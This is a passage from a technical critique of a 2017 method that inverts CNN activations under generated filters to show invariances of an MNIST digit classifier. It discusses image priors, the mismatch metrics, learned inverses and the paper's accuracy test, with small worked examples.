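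Adding two more filters to the two-pixel example produces this situation. Let the original filters be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which give the targets 1, 1 and 2 for x = (1, 1). Only the first filter changes, again to (1, 0.5). Together, the second and third equations require both pixels to be 1, but then the first filter gives 1.5 instead of 1. The squared mismatch is smallest at about (0.67, 1.11), where the filters give 1.22, 1.11 and 1.78. It is 0.11 there, down from 0.25 at (1, 1).

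An exception occurs when one transformation of the image undoes the changes to all the filters at once, which is the case the method relies on. For example, if the weights in all three filters double, halving both pixels restores every activation, even though there are still more equations than unknowns. An exact match would therefore be a substantial finding in a layer with far more independent activations than pixels, but in a layer with fewer activations than pixels, it could easily come from having enough free pixels to adjust.

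Counting equations also leaves out the limits on what the lower layers can produce. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) describes the full set of inputs that give a certain output y for one ReLU layer with weights w and biases b. The input v must satisfy w_j·v + b_j = y_j for each positive output y_j, and w_i·v + b_i ≤ 0 for each output y_i that is zero. If the input comes from an earlier ReLU layer, none of its entries can be negative. Carlsson notes that the set of inputs meeting these conditions can be empty, contain a single point or fill a whole region.

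Gradient descent can fail even if an exact match exists. Suppose the profile includes a ReLU and the filter changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1.2). The new filter gives −0.2 for x = (1, 1), which ReLU turns into 0, while the target is 1. The image (1, 0) would match exactly, but a small change to either pixel of x leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and descent never changes the image. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran into this problem when they matched activations directly after a ReLU, starting from noise. They solved it by computing the gradient as if that ReLU let negative numbers through. The problem is less common when descent starts from x and the filters have changed only slightly, because most positive activations stay positive.

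### When many images match

Conversely, the lower layers may discard information about the image. Two images that give the same h(x) have the same profile under every code, so only the penalty and the starting point determine which one the search finds.

Behrmann and colleagues measured how often a ReLU layer's output determines its input. The positive outputs determine the input if they supply as many independent equations as there are input numbers. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and gave its first layer 3,500 units so that roughly 784 would be positive for a typical digit. For test images with at least 784 positive outputs, they treated the input as unique. Between 723 and 784, the set of inputs with the same output was bounded for some images and unbounded for others, and below 723 it was always unbounded. In a network with only 100 first-layer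 units, they altered an image of a 3 to look like a 6 and like a 4 without changing any of the layer's outputs.

A layer can lack both a unique best image and an exact match. Suppose the layer has 1,568 activations, but an earlier pooling layer passes on only 600 numbers. To first order, at least 184 independent directions of change in the 784 pixels don't affect the profile, so the best image is not unique. The profile can also change in at most 600 of its 1,568 directions, so an exact match is unlikely.

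*Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) gives three exact characterisations of when a single ReLU layer determines its input, and formulas for recovering that input, but leaves stacks of such layers as a central open question. For a particular small image, one can still compute J_x and count the independent directions of change that affect the profile. Doing this for each original image in the 2017 paper would show how much of the matched input the activations determined.

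Gradient descent without a penalty doesn't change the image along directions that have no effect on the profile. The matched input therefore keeps those details from x, which may be partly why it looks like a handwritten digit. Searches that start from noise don't inherit these details. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, ran ordinary inversion on a ResNet50 from three random starts. All three runs matched the target activations about equally well, but the images only weakly resembled the original.

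### Measuring the remaining mismatch

An exact match may not exist, and the descent may miss one that does, so each cell of a grid needs a number for the remaining mismatch. The image alone is a poor guide to that mismatch. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the activations of VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs, then searched for the image that best fitted the noisy target. They measured changes by correlation distance, which is 0 for two identical patterns and 1 for two uncorrelated ones. In the lower layers, they could move the target by as much as 0.7 and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original.

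They attribute this to redundancy. The activations of a wide layer have many more dimensions than the images that produce them, so most of the random noise lies in directions that no image can reach, and adding it hardly changes the best-fitting image. A change of filters is less random, and an image may well be able to cancel more of it. But the experiment shows that a search can return a clean, familiar-looking picture while most of the mismatch remains.

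Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the mismatch by the average distance between the activations of different test images, because a distance of 0.1 is large if all the activations lie close together and negligible if they are spread far apart. They inverted twenty successive stages of a photograph classifier, with a penalty chosen for each, and the average error ranged from 8.5% to 25.7%. The original image was an exact match in every case, so these errors came only from the penalty and the descent. When activations are matched across two sets of filters, there may also be error because no exact match exists.

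Feather and colleagues also used the same filters on both sides, but they checked their matches more strictly. They compared the activations using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio, and compared each measure with its distribution over a million random pairs of training examples. They kept an image only if it scored higher than the random pairs on all three measures and received the same class label as the original.

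For a small grid, even this test would be too easy. The code has barely changed, so the profile of x under the new filters is already much closer to the target than the profile of a random image would be, and x would probably pass without any descent at all. A more useful number is the squared mismatch after the descent divided by the squared mismatch at the start:

‖a(x′_k|z_k) − a(x|z)‖² / ‖a(x|z_k) − a(x|z)‖².

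The ratio is 0 for an exact match and 1 if the descent did not reduce the mismatch. The single-filter example ends at 0 and the three-filter example at 0.44, although (0.6, 0.8) and (0.67, 1.11) look like equally reasonable images. The ratio is undefined in the centre cell, where the starting mismatch is zero.

Kilcher and colleagues published their grids without reporting the mismatch for any cell. A cell with a ratio near 0 would show an image that compensates for the change of filters. If the ratio were near 1, the image's differences from x could come almost entirely from the penalty.

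## The natural-image prior and its effect on the result

The penalty Ψ in the matching objective favours some images over others regardless of the activations they produce in the network, so every matched input reflects both the layer and Ψ. Kilcher and colleagues call Ψ a natural-image prior, meaning a built-in preference for realistic images, and take it from Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 work on inversion.

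### Why a close match can look like noise

A search that starts from random noise can match its target almost perfectly and still end with an image that looks like noise. One reason is that the descent doesn't change combinations of pixels that don't affect the layer's output. If there are thousands of these combinations, thousands of random values from the starting noise remain in the image.

The other reason is that a classifier learns only from realistic images. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi described its behaviour on anything else as essentially unspecified. A fine pattern of light and dark pixels that no camera would record can therefore produce nearly the same activations as a photograph. They had already seen this in 2014, when they greatly reduced the penalty and still matched the activations very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. In the later experiments,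 random high-frequency detail (variation from one pixel to the next) came to dominate the images as they removed the penalty.

Starting from a real image avoids the leftover noise, but it makes the result harder to interpret. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes searches that started from one photograph and changed it to match the activations produced by another. With an ordinary classifier, the result often looked more like the starting photograph than the target.

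### The two penalty terms

The first of Mahendran and Vedaldi's two terms is the α-norm,

R_α(x) = Σ |x(i, j)|^α, with α = 6,

which adds up the sixth powers of all the pixel values after subtracting the mean. Its purpose is to keep pixels within a normal range. A pixel at half the usual limit adds 1/64 as much as one at the limit, while a pixel at twice the limit adds 64 times as much, so the term has little effect until a value becomes extreme. Some networks need this because they contain normalisation layers, which cancel out the overall scale of an image. Matching alone would then do nothing to stop the pixel values from growing.

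The second term is total variation:

R_V(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2).

The total variation term compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below, and is zero for a uniform image. In the standard version β is 1, and a rise in brightness from 0 to 1 along a row adds 1 to the penalty, whether it happens in one jump or in four steps of 0.25. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this version left isolated spikes in the image, at the positions that the network's pooling layers sample. They therefore used β = 2, where the jump still adds 1 but the four steps add only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. This removes the spikes by spreading changes over more pixels, but it also washes out edges. With β = 2 the term is a quadratic penalty on high frequencies, as they acknowledged in 2016, and no longer total variation in the usual sense.

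### Balancing the match against the penalty

The complete objective is

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x),

where Φ gives the layer's activations and Φ₀ is the target. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² keeps the first term between about 0 and 1 near a solution, regardless of the layer's size. The factor σ is the average length of a natural image, treated as a vector of pixel values, so x itself can have a length of about 1.

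For an image of H by W pixels with values between −B and B, Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest starting from

λ_α ≈ σ^α / (HW·B^α) and λ_V ≈ σ^β / (HW·(aB)^β),

where a is a small fraction, such as 1%, that relates differences between neighbouring pixels to the full range. With these weights, each penalty comes to about 1 for an image with typical values.

Their gradient descent uses momentum, which means that each step includes 0.9 times the previous one. If E is the objective and η the step size, then

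μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E, and x ← x + μ.

With momentum, the steps grow to ten times their original size when the gradient stays the same. The descent runs for a few hundred steps, then continues with η ten times smaller until it converges. Momentum would not change the answer to the unpenalised two-pixel problem, because every step is still a multiple of the new filter.

Kilcher and colleagues say that they use this loss function, but their printed objective doesn't divide the squared mismatch by anything or put a weight on Ψ. They also don't give values for α or β. If they minimised the formula as printed, the balance between the mismatch and the penalty would depend on the scale of the layer's activations. Doubling all the activations would quadruple the mismatch term and leave the penalty unchanged.

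### Three penalty strengths on AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the penalty's effect using AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, whose units each take the previous layer's entire output as input. They took 100 validation photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and inverted all twenty stages of the network, starting from random noise. They kept λ_α fixed and tried λ_V values of 0.5, 5 and 50. The table gives the average error for five of the stages, as a percentage of the typical distance between the activations of different photographs.

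| Stage | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Third convolution | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| Last layer | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

The strongest penalty quadruples the error at the first convolution but adds only about three percentage points at the last layer. The first convolution's outputs almost determine the image, so any smoothing makes the match worse. The last layer has only 1,000 outputs, and many images, including smooth ones, produce nearly the same values. A low error under a strong penalty can therefore mean that the penalty, rather than the layer's outputs, determined most of the image.

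For the images they published, Mahendran and Vedaldi used the weakest setting in the first six stages, the middle one in the next six and the strongest in the last eight. They chose partly by eye, because they wanted pictures that people could interpret. At the fifth convolution, this choice doubled the error. In 2016, they asked 13 people to compare pairs of reconstructions and pick the one whose content was easier to understand. Using at least a weak penalty was always better than using none, and the deepest layers needed a strong one.

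Repeating the search from different noise gave several reconstructions of the same photograph. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the last layers of AlexNet showed multiple copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and sizes. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from one late convolutional layer of VGG-VD, a deeper classifier, had the legs in slightly different positions each time. An abstract pattern kept its texture, but its corners moved and its patches changed colour.

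These variations are reasonable evidence of what the layer tolerates, not just the result of failed searches. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search from 24 starting points for each of 24 photographs, and the errors for a given photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest penalty. With a suitable penalty for each layer, the network usually gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same class as the original. The penalty was also the same in every run, so the variations did not come from changing it.

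Features that all the reconstructions share are weaker evidence. In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded from the lack of detail in the deepest reconstructions that the network keeps only a sketch of the object. But these images were made with the strongest penalty, which itself removes detail. Their later argument is sounder. They attribute the large green areas in some reconstructions to the network because the penalty treats all colour channels equally.

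### The two-pixel search with a penalty

In the two-pixel example, the filter changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), the target is 1 and the search starts from x = (1, 1). Adding a penalty on the squared length of the image, with weight 0.25, gives the objective

(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1)² + 0.25(x₁² + x₂²).

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which requires x₁ = 2x₂ and gives about (0.67, 0.33). The profile there is 0.83 instead of 1. Without the penalty, the search ended at (0.6, 0.8) with an exact match. The penalty made the match worse and increased the distance to x from 0.45 to 0.75.

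The objective now has only one minimum, so a search from any starting point converges to the same image. The combination x₁ − 2x₂, which used to keep its starting value, now shrinks towards zero. With a step size of 0.4, it loses a fifth of its value at every step.

Reducing the weight improves the match but doesn't restore the old answer:

| Weight of the penalty | Image at convergence | Profile |
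|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.83 |
| 0.025 | (0.78, 0.39) | 0.98 |
| 0.0025 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.998 |

As the weight approaches zero, the result approaches (0.8, 0.4), the exact match closest to the black image (0, 0), rather than (0.6, 0.8), the exact match closest to x. But a weak penalty takes many steps to have this effect. With a weight of 0.0025 and the same step size, the image after 300 steps is about (0.69, 0.62), roughly halfway between the two matches.

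The squared length is only a simple stand-in for the borrowed penalty. If we replace it with the quadratic variation term (x₂ − x₁)², any positive weight leads to (0.67, 0.67), which matches exactly and has no variation. The starting point again makes no difference at convergence.

In these examples, a search that starts from x ends close to x, as Kilcher and colleagues expect, only if there is no penalty or the search stops before a weak penalty has taken full effect. A real network's objective usually has many minima, so the starting point can still determine which one the search reaches. But the penalty shifts each minimum and removes some of the detail from x that the layer would have let the image keep. It removes variation between adjacent pixels first, because the quadratic term acts most strongly on it, while broad shapes last longer. How much detail the penalty removed in the 2017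 experiments depends on its weight and the number of steps, and the paper reports neither.

### A photographic prior on handwritten digits

A photograph contains many gradual changes of brightness, whereas a handwritten digit is mostly uniform background with abrupt changes at the edges of the stroke. The variation term penalises these abrupt changes. A stroke two pixels wide might have the cross-section 0 0 1 1 0 0, which has a quadratic variation of 2. Softening it to 0 0.25 0.75 0.75 0.25 0 makes the stroke wider and dimmer, keeping the same total brightness but reducing the variation to about 0.63. Kilcher and colleagues report changes of stroke width and brightness for the second layer, and the penalty alone could produce such changes.

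The α-norm also penalizes a digit's strokes far more than its background. If black is 0, white is 1 and the mean brightness is 0.13, subtracting the mean leaves white at 0.87 and black at −0.13. A white pixel then adds about 90,000 times as much to the sixth-power penalty as a black one. If this term has enough weight to matter, it dims the strokes and barely changes the background.

Weights chosen for photographs would not suit digits, because the formulas for the weights depend on the number of pixels, their range and the average length of an image. Neither term in the penalty contains information about handwriting. A smooth grey blob has a lower penalty than a well-formed 7, so the penalty cannot be the reason a matched input keeps looking like a digit.

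### Controls for the effect of the penalty

The most direct control is to run the search with the penalty but leave the code unchanged. Any change in the image then comes from the penalty and how far the layer lets it alter the image. In the two-pixel example with the squared-length penalty of 0.25, keeping the filter at (1, 0) takes the image from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0). The second pixel goes to zero because the filter gives it no weight.

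This control can reverse the interpretation of a result. Changing the filter seems to darken the second pixel when the matched input (0.67, 0.33) is compared with the original (1, 1), but brightens it when the matched input is compared with the control (0.8, 0). The centre cell of each grid could have served as this control, but according to the captions in the 2017 paper, matching produced only the other cells.

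Subtracting the control doesn't fully remove the penalty's influence, because the penalty also affects how the image responds to the new filter. A second control is to repeat each search with several penalty weights, including zero. A change that grows with the weight probably comes from the penalty, but one that keeps its form as the weight falls and the mismatch shrinks is more likely to come from the filters.

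Onoo and colleagues applied both kinds of control to their inversions of noisy activations from VGG19. Their searches used a deep image prior, which generates the image through an auxiliary network not trained on other images, because its structure suppresses fine noise. They repeated the inversions by adjusting pixels directly, and they also removed VGG19 and used the prior alone to recover photographs from noisy pixels. The prior alone tolerated noise of 0.32 on average, on their scale of correlation distance. In three early and middle layers of VGG19, the searches tolerated 0.73 to 0.81, so the prior could not account for most of that robustness. For one layer in the fourth block the figure was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is too close to 0.32 to support the same conclusion, and for the fifth block it was only 0.11.

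### Learned inverses

A second network can learn to turn activations back into images, which replaces both the search and the hand-written penalty. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained such networks on pairs of photographs and activations in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. Each network minimises the average squared error between its output and the photograph, so the ideal output is the average of all natural images that could have produced the given activations. A pixel that is black in half of those images and white in the other half comes out mid-grey, so blur in the output indicates which details the activations do not determine.

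The average is over natural images, so the training photographs supply a prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed how strong this prior is by inverting features calculated from greyscale images. Their networks often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, and sometimes coloured other things wrongly. The networks also produced somewhat realistic pictures when given random values in place of the activations of AlexNet's fully connected layers.

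The choice of inversion method can change the conclusion about invariance. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from AlexNet's higher layers lost the original colours and positions, which suggests that these layers discard them. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted the same layers and recovered both, though with blur. Even from the last layer, they recovered an apple's colour after changing it from red to green or blue. The two results are compatible if colour affects the activations only slightly, so that a layer is nearly invariant to colour but still encodes it. A penalised search can leave such small differences in activation uncorrected, while a network trained to invert the layer can learn to infer colour from them.

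An average cannot show the individual images that share a set of activations. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) generates such images with a GAN based on BigGAN, a large generator of photographs. The generator receives a classifier's final scores, one per class, and 120 random numbers. The discriminator checks whether an image looks real and whether it fits the scores. Changing the random numbers while keeping the scores fixed produced images that differed mostly in pose, size, position and small details of shape. The generator often flipped an image left to right but never upside down, possibly because the classifiers had trained on mirrored and shifted photographs.

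Some of these variations may matter to the classifier, although Teterwak and colleagues treat them as information it has discarded. When they put reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back through the classifier, a standard ResNet-152 assigned the original class to only 49.3% of them, and a version trained to resist misleading noise did so for 54%. About half of the reconstructions had therefore changed in a way that affected their classification. The generator can also miss subtle invariances if its discriminator never learned to detect them.

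They also inverted the scores for photographs rotated by 90 degrees. The reconstructed animals were badly distorted, but textures came out fairly well. The classifier and the generator were both trained on upright photographs, so the experiment doesn't show which of them failed. The same problem applies to MNIST digits put through this photograph-trained system, although the noise-resistant classifier gave much better reconstructions of them than the standard one.

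*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model can already generate realistic pictures, and its weights stay fixed. A trainable copy of some of its blocks receives the classifier's activations and adds corrections to the original blocks' outputs. The activations come from the classifier's last stage that still has a spatial layout, for example 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 in ResNet50. The only text prompt is a generic request for a high-quality image. Different random starts give different images, as in the GAN.

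Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three classifiers. They compared activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Classifier | Similarity of activations | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% |

The FeatInv images look realistic, but a similarity of 0.40 is far from a match. With a weak penalty, Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained closely matching activations but unnatural images. A difference between a FeatInv image and its original could be something the classifier is invariant to, or an error by the diffusion model.

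ConvNeXt gave the ResNet50 reconstructions the same class as the originals 60% of the time, and SwinV2 did so 65% of the time, about as often as ResNet50 itself. If the reconstructions had depended mainly on peculiarities of ResNet50, the other two classifiers should have matched the original class less often. The method therefore seems to preserve content that classifiers have in common, and may miss the invariances peculiar to one of them. On artistic images unlike its training photographs, FeatInv kept the content but changed the style more. Neukirch and colleagues say that inverting altered activations reliably would require a way to detect activations outside the model's scope.

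A learned inverse gives firmer evidence when used to compare two networks under the same conditions. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of one design on the same 115,000 photographs to invert SigLIP and SigLIP2, two image encoders with the same architecture but different training objectives. The SigLIP2 reconstructions were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested. Both decoders learned their priors from the same photographs, so the difference probably comes from the encoders.

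### Measuring a layer without reconstructing the whole image

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, object that reconstructing a whole image mixes the contributions of all the layers below with the inverse's own prior over natural images. This applies to the hand-written penalty as well as to learned inverses. Their alternative inverts one layer at a time. They take the small patch of input that a layer's filters read at one position and calculate the layer's output there. A linear formula, fitted to 40,000 such patches, then predicts the patch from the output. The score is

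R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches),

measured on new patches, so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

Across nine ImageNet classifiers, the score generally fell with depth. In seven of them, it dropped from about 1.0 at the first layer with filters larger than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. Some of this loss comes from the architecture, since a layer with few outputs cannot preserve a complicated patch. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with random filters instead of trained ones. In 10 of 13 trained models, including four trained on smaller images, the trained filters preserved less on average than the random ones. The differences were small, from −0.103 for AlexNet to +0.039 for a ResNet18, so most of the loss would have occurred without training.

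The fitted formula still depends on the patches used to fit it, and a more flexible decoder can recover more from layers that compress their input heavily. The method also gives a score instead of a picture, so it cannot show which strokes of a digit a layer ignores. But its random-filter control could also be used with the 2017 method. Running the same search and penalty on an untrained network would show how much of a grid's appearance depends on what the classifier learned.

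## What the grids of handwritten digits show

Kilcher and colleagues tried their method on one network, a digit classifier with five convolutional layers. They trained it on MNIST for ten epochs (passes through the training images). The network uses ReLU, max-pooling and batch normalisation. During training, batch normalisation subtracts each feature map's average over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, it uses stored values for the average and standard deviation.

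They trained one generator for the fourth layer's filters and another for the second layer's. They started with the fourth because it is one of the last layers, where they expected the invariances to be "very high-level and highly nonlinear". The paper has about 57 grids for the fourth layer, most of them in an appendix, and six for the second.

It also has six pictures of generated fourth-layer filters. Each filter has a separate small grid of weights for every map from the third layer, which is too much for one picture, so Kilcher and colleagues added up the weights over a third of the maps at a time. This hides some differences between filters. For example, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 in the same third look the same as two zeros.

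### Reading a grid

The original digit is in the middle of each grid, and the cells furthest from it go with the largest changes to the filters.

Opposite cells are the most informative to compare. For small changes to the code, reversing the change reverses its effect on the image, but the smoothing from the natural-image prior stays about the same. Suppose a pixel is 0.8 in the original, 0.7 in one cell and 0.5 in the opposite cell. The two cells average 0.6, so about 0.2 of the darkening is common to both and probably comes from the prior. The remaining 0.1 in each direction comes from the code. This split is less reliable for larger changes, whose effects don't reverse exactly. If a stroke is softer than the original on both sides of the grid, the change of filters is probably not the main cause.

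Comparing one grid with another is harder because Kilcher and colleagues don't say whether any two grids share the same code coordinates. If a coordinate controlled a transformation the way an angle controls a rotation, it should have a similar effect on a 4 and on a 7, but readers can't check this from the published grids.

### The fourth layer and the second

Kilcher and colleagues report simple changes in brightness and stroke width for the second layer. They describe the fourth-layer results as highly nonlinear, high-level transformations of the data, without naming any particular change.

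"Nonlinear" seems to mean that the changes are more complicated than the affine transformations, such as shifts and rotations, that earlier work had mostly covered. But thickening a stroke without enlarging the digit isn't affine either, so the word doesn't distinguish the two layers. "High-level" suggests a change to the shape or style of the whole digit, which Kilcher and colleagues judged by eye. They could have measured it by finding the shift, rotation, stretch, slant and brightness that best turned the original into each matched input, then reporting how much of the change remained.

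To their credit, they predicted the difference between the layers before running the second experiment. They expected an early layer to give changes that were "more low-level and more pixel-local", and they describe the six grids that way.

However, the layout of a network could produce this difference without any learning. Each activation depends on only a patch of the image, and the patch grows with depth. Kilcher and colleagues don't give their filter sizes, but suppose the filters are 3 by 3 and a 2 by 2 pooling step follows each of the first two layers. A second-layer activation then depends on a patch 8 pixels wide, and a fourth-layer activation on one 26 pixels wide, in an image 28 pixels wide. Even with random weights, matching the second layer would mostly constrain local detail, while matching the fourth would involve almost the whole digit at once.

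The two sets of grids may also differ in the range of codes or in the balance between the match and the penalty, so they are weak evidence that deeper layers learn higher-level invariances.

### The accuracy test

Kilcher and colleagues also wanted to show that the generated filters still allow good classification. They drew ten random codes and ran each image through the layer ten times, once with each set of filters. They then averaged the outputs,

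(1/10) Σ Conv(h(x), G(z_i)),

and passed the average to the next layer. Finally, they retrained all the later layers. The test accuracy was 0.982, compared with 0.971 for the original network. They don't say which layer they used, but it was presumably the fourth.

The argument is that averaging over generated filters is a kind of pooling. It would make the network less sensitive to the transformations the generator has learned, as ordinary pooling does for small shifts. The averaging did not reduce accuracy, which is what the argument predicts if those transformations are irrelevant to the task.

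MNIST's standard test set has 10,000 images, so the two accuracies correspond to about 180 and 290 errors. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. It could still come from the retraining, which lets the later layers adapt to whatever activations they receive. A good result after retraining doesn't show that the generated filters can replace the real ones in the original network without retraining.

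The original network also had plenty of room to improve. Ghiasi-Shirazi (2017), in *Generalizing the Convolution Operator in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with only two convolutional layers on MNIST for 30 epochs and reached 99.1%. The same paper describes what happened when both of those layers kept their random initial filters and only the rest of the network trained:

| Experiment | Convolutional filters | Test accuracy |
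|---|---|---|
| Kilcher and colleagues | All trained | 97.1% |
| Kilcher and colleagues | One layer replaced by the average of ten generated sets, later layers retrained | 98.2% |
| Ghiasi-Shirazi | All trained | 99.1% |
| Ghiasi-Shirazi | All random, later layers trained | 98.2% |

The networks are different, so this is not a proper control. But it shows that a network can reach 98.2% on MNIST with untrained filters, as long as its later layers are trained to work with them.

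*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) gives one reason why later layers can compensate so well. If a layer of 1 by 1 filters directly follows a layer of random filters, the two are equivalent to a single layer whose filters are weighted sums of the random ones. With enough random filters, training can produce any filter needed. Several photograph classifiers that contain such 1 by 1 layers lost only 1.6 to 1.9% in accuracy when their other filters stayed random, while classifiers without them lost at least 16%. The 2017 network has a ReLU between layers, so the equivalence isn't exact there.

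Random filters do much worse in some larger networks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), accuracy fell quickly with one or two layers of random filters and was close to chance with three or more. MNIST is therefore a lenient dataset for this test, and the same procedure would be more informative on harder images.

Kilcher and colleagues could have separated the effect of the filters from that of retraining if they had retrained the later layers for the same time with the original filters, and again with random ones, but they report neither test. They also don't report the accuracy of a single generated set of filters with the later layers unchanged, which would have directly tested whether the generator produces substitutes for the real layer.

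### Ten convolutions or one

The averaging has a problem of its own. A convolution only multiplies and adds, so the average of ten convolutions of the same input is a single convolution with the average filter:

(1/10) Σ Conv(h(x), G(z_i)) = Conv(h(x), Ḡ), where Ḡ = (1/10) Σ G(z_i).

Yang, Le and colleagues (2019) use this identity to save computation in *CondConv*. Their layers mix several filters in proportions that depend on the image, adding up the filters first so that each layer needs only one convolution. They note that if the proportions are the same for every image, the layer has no more capacity than an ordinary one. This is the case in the 2017 test, where every proportion is one tenth.

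If Kilcher and colleagues ran the formula as printed, they measured the accuracy of one fixed set of filters, Ḡ, which the generator might never produce for any code. The performance of Ḡ is weak evidence about the ten sets used to compute it. The earlier example with two-pixel images shows this. The first pixel is 0 or 1, the second is always 1, and the real filter is (1, 0). The table shows two possible pairs of generated filters.

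| Generated filters | Outputs when the first pixel is 0 | Outputs when it is 1 | Average filter | Average outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 2 and 0 | (1, 0) | 0 or 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | (0, 0.5) | always 0.5 |

In the first row, neither filter gives the right activations, but their average is exactly the real filter. In the second row, either filter alone distinguishes the two images, but their average doesn't. A generator that added independent random errors to the real filters would also do well, because averaging ten sets cuts the typical error to about a third.

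The identity also weakens the comparison with pooling. Averaging the filter with rows 0 1 and 2 3 over all four quarter-turns makes every weight 1.5. The averaged filter is perfectly invariant to quarter-turns of the patch beneath it, but only because it now measures just the patch's total brightness. Averaging can therefore destroy information that the classifier needs even when the transformations are irrelevant.

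A nonlinearity before the averaging would change this. If two filters give 1 and −1, applying ReLU before averaging gives 0.5, while averaging first gives 0. Ten sets of filters with a ReLU or max-pooling in each branch therefore amount to a wider layer, with up to ten times as many distinct filters, rather than to a single set. The extra width might raise the accuracy by itself. Batch normalisation with stored values wouldn't make this difference, since it only rescales and shifts each map. This formula, like the one for the activation profile, includes only a convolution, but Kilcher and colleagues may have left out the other operations for brevity.

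### The spread of the generated filters

Kilcher and colleagues also checked how varied the generated filters are. They used multidimensional scaling, which places items as points in the plane so that the distances between points match the distances between items as closely as possible. Their map shows the original filters and the filters generated from random codes, with a different colour for the versions of each original filter. The clusters are large, and they conclude that the generator hasn't merely copied the real filters. Because the accuracy stayed high, they also conclude that they had "truly captured the invariances of the data" with regard to the task.

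The first conclusion is reasonable. The second combines results about two different things, the variety of the individual filter sets and the accuracy of their average.

Very different filters can also produce the same output. If two of the maps entering a layer are always equal, adding 1 to a weight on the first map and subtracting 1 from the matching weight on the second changes the filter a great deal but leaves its output the same for every image. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes more general cases where many settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping two filters has no effect on a network's output if the next layer's weights are swapped to match, and batch normalisation cancels any positive rescaling of a filter.

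Rescaling the filters could produce a misleading grid. If the generator multiplies all the filters in a layer by 1.1, the search can restore the old activations by dimming the image slightly, and the grid then shows a change in brightness. Batch normalisation cancels the rescaling only when it recalculates its averages over many images, and it doesn't cancel the dimming of a single image. The brightness changes in the second-layer grids could therefore come from a redundancy in the weights rather than an invariance to brightness. The discriminator limits how far the scale can drift, but small drifts might go undetected.

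More recent work compares the behavior of generated networks as well as their weights. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, examined four methods that learn from collections of trained networks and then generate new ones. To compare two classifiers, they divided the number of test images that both get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. A generated network is new in a useful sense if it is accurate but makes different mistakes from those made by the networks in the collection.

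A much simpler method, adding random noise to the weights of a trained network, did about as well as, or better than, three of the four methods. The fourth beat the noise, but its results closely matched those from averaging the weights of 16 networks in its collection.

The 2017 generator learned from activations instead of a collection of networks, so these results don't apply to it, but the noise baseline does. Ten noisy copies of the real fourth-layer filters would form clusters on the map, with sizes determined by the amount of noise, and their average would be close to the real filters. The copies would probably pass both of the 2017 checks without containing any transformation of handwriting.

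### The missing measurements

Kilcher and colleagues don't report the mismatch in each cell, the range of the codes or the weight of the penalty, so a reader can't tell whether a nearly unchanged digit means that the filters hardly changed, that the search stopped early or that the layer is sensitive to everything else. Their ICLR 2018 version has the same experiments and also omits these numbers.

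They also leave out the unmodified network's predictions for the matched inputs, which would have been the easiest thing to measure because it takes only one run of the original classifier on each image. They describe the changes as irrelevant to the classification task, but the grids only let readers judge whether a distorted 7 still looks like a 7, and the network might classify it differently. A table showing the network's prediction for each image in the grid, and the probability it gave to the original digit, would have shown how often the predicted class stayed the same and how quickly the network's confidence fell towards the edges.

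All this evidence comes from one network and one small greyscale dataset. The digits can vary in shape, thickness and brightness, but not in colour, background or viewpoint. Kilcher and colleagues suggested colour images as future work.

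## Whether a matched input reveals an invariance of the network

Kilcher and colleagues describe the changes in their grids as irrelevant to the classification task, but they don't explain why a match between two different sets of filters should show this. The argument below is a reconstruction, and seems to be the simplest one that would support their conclusion:

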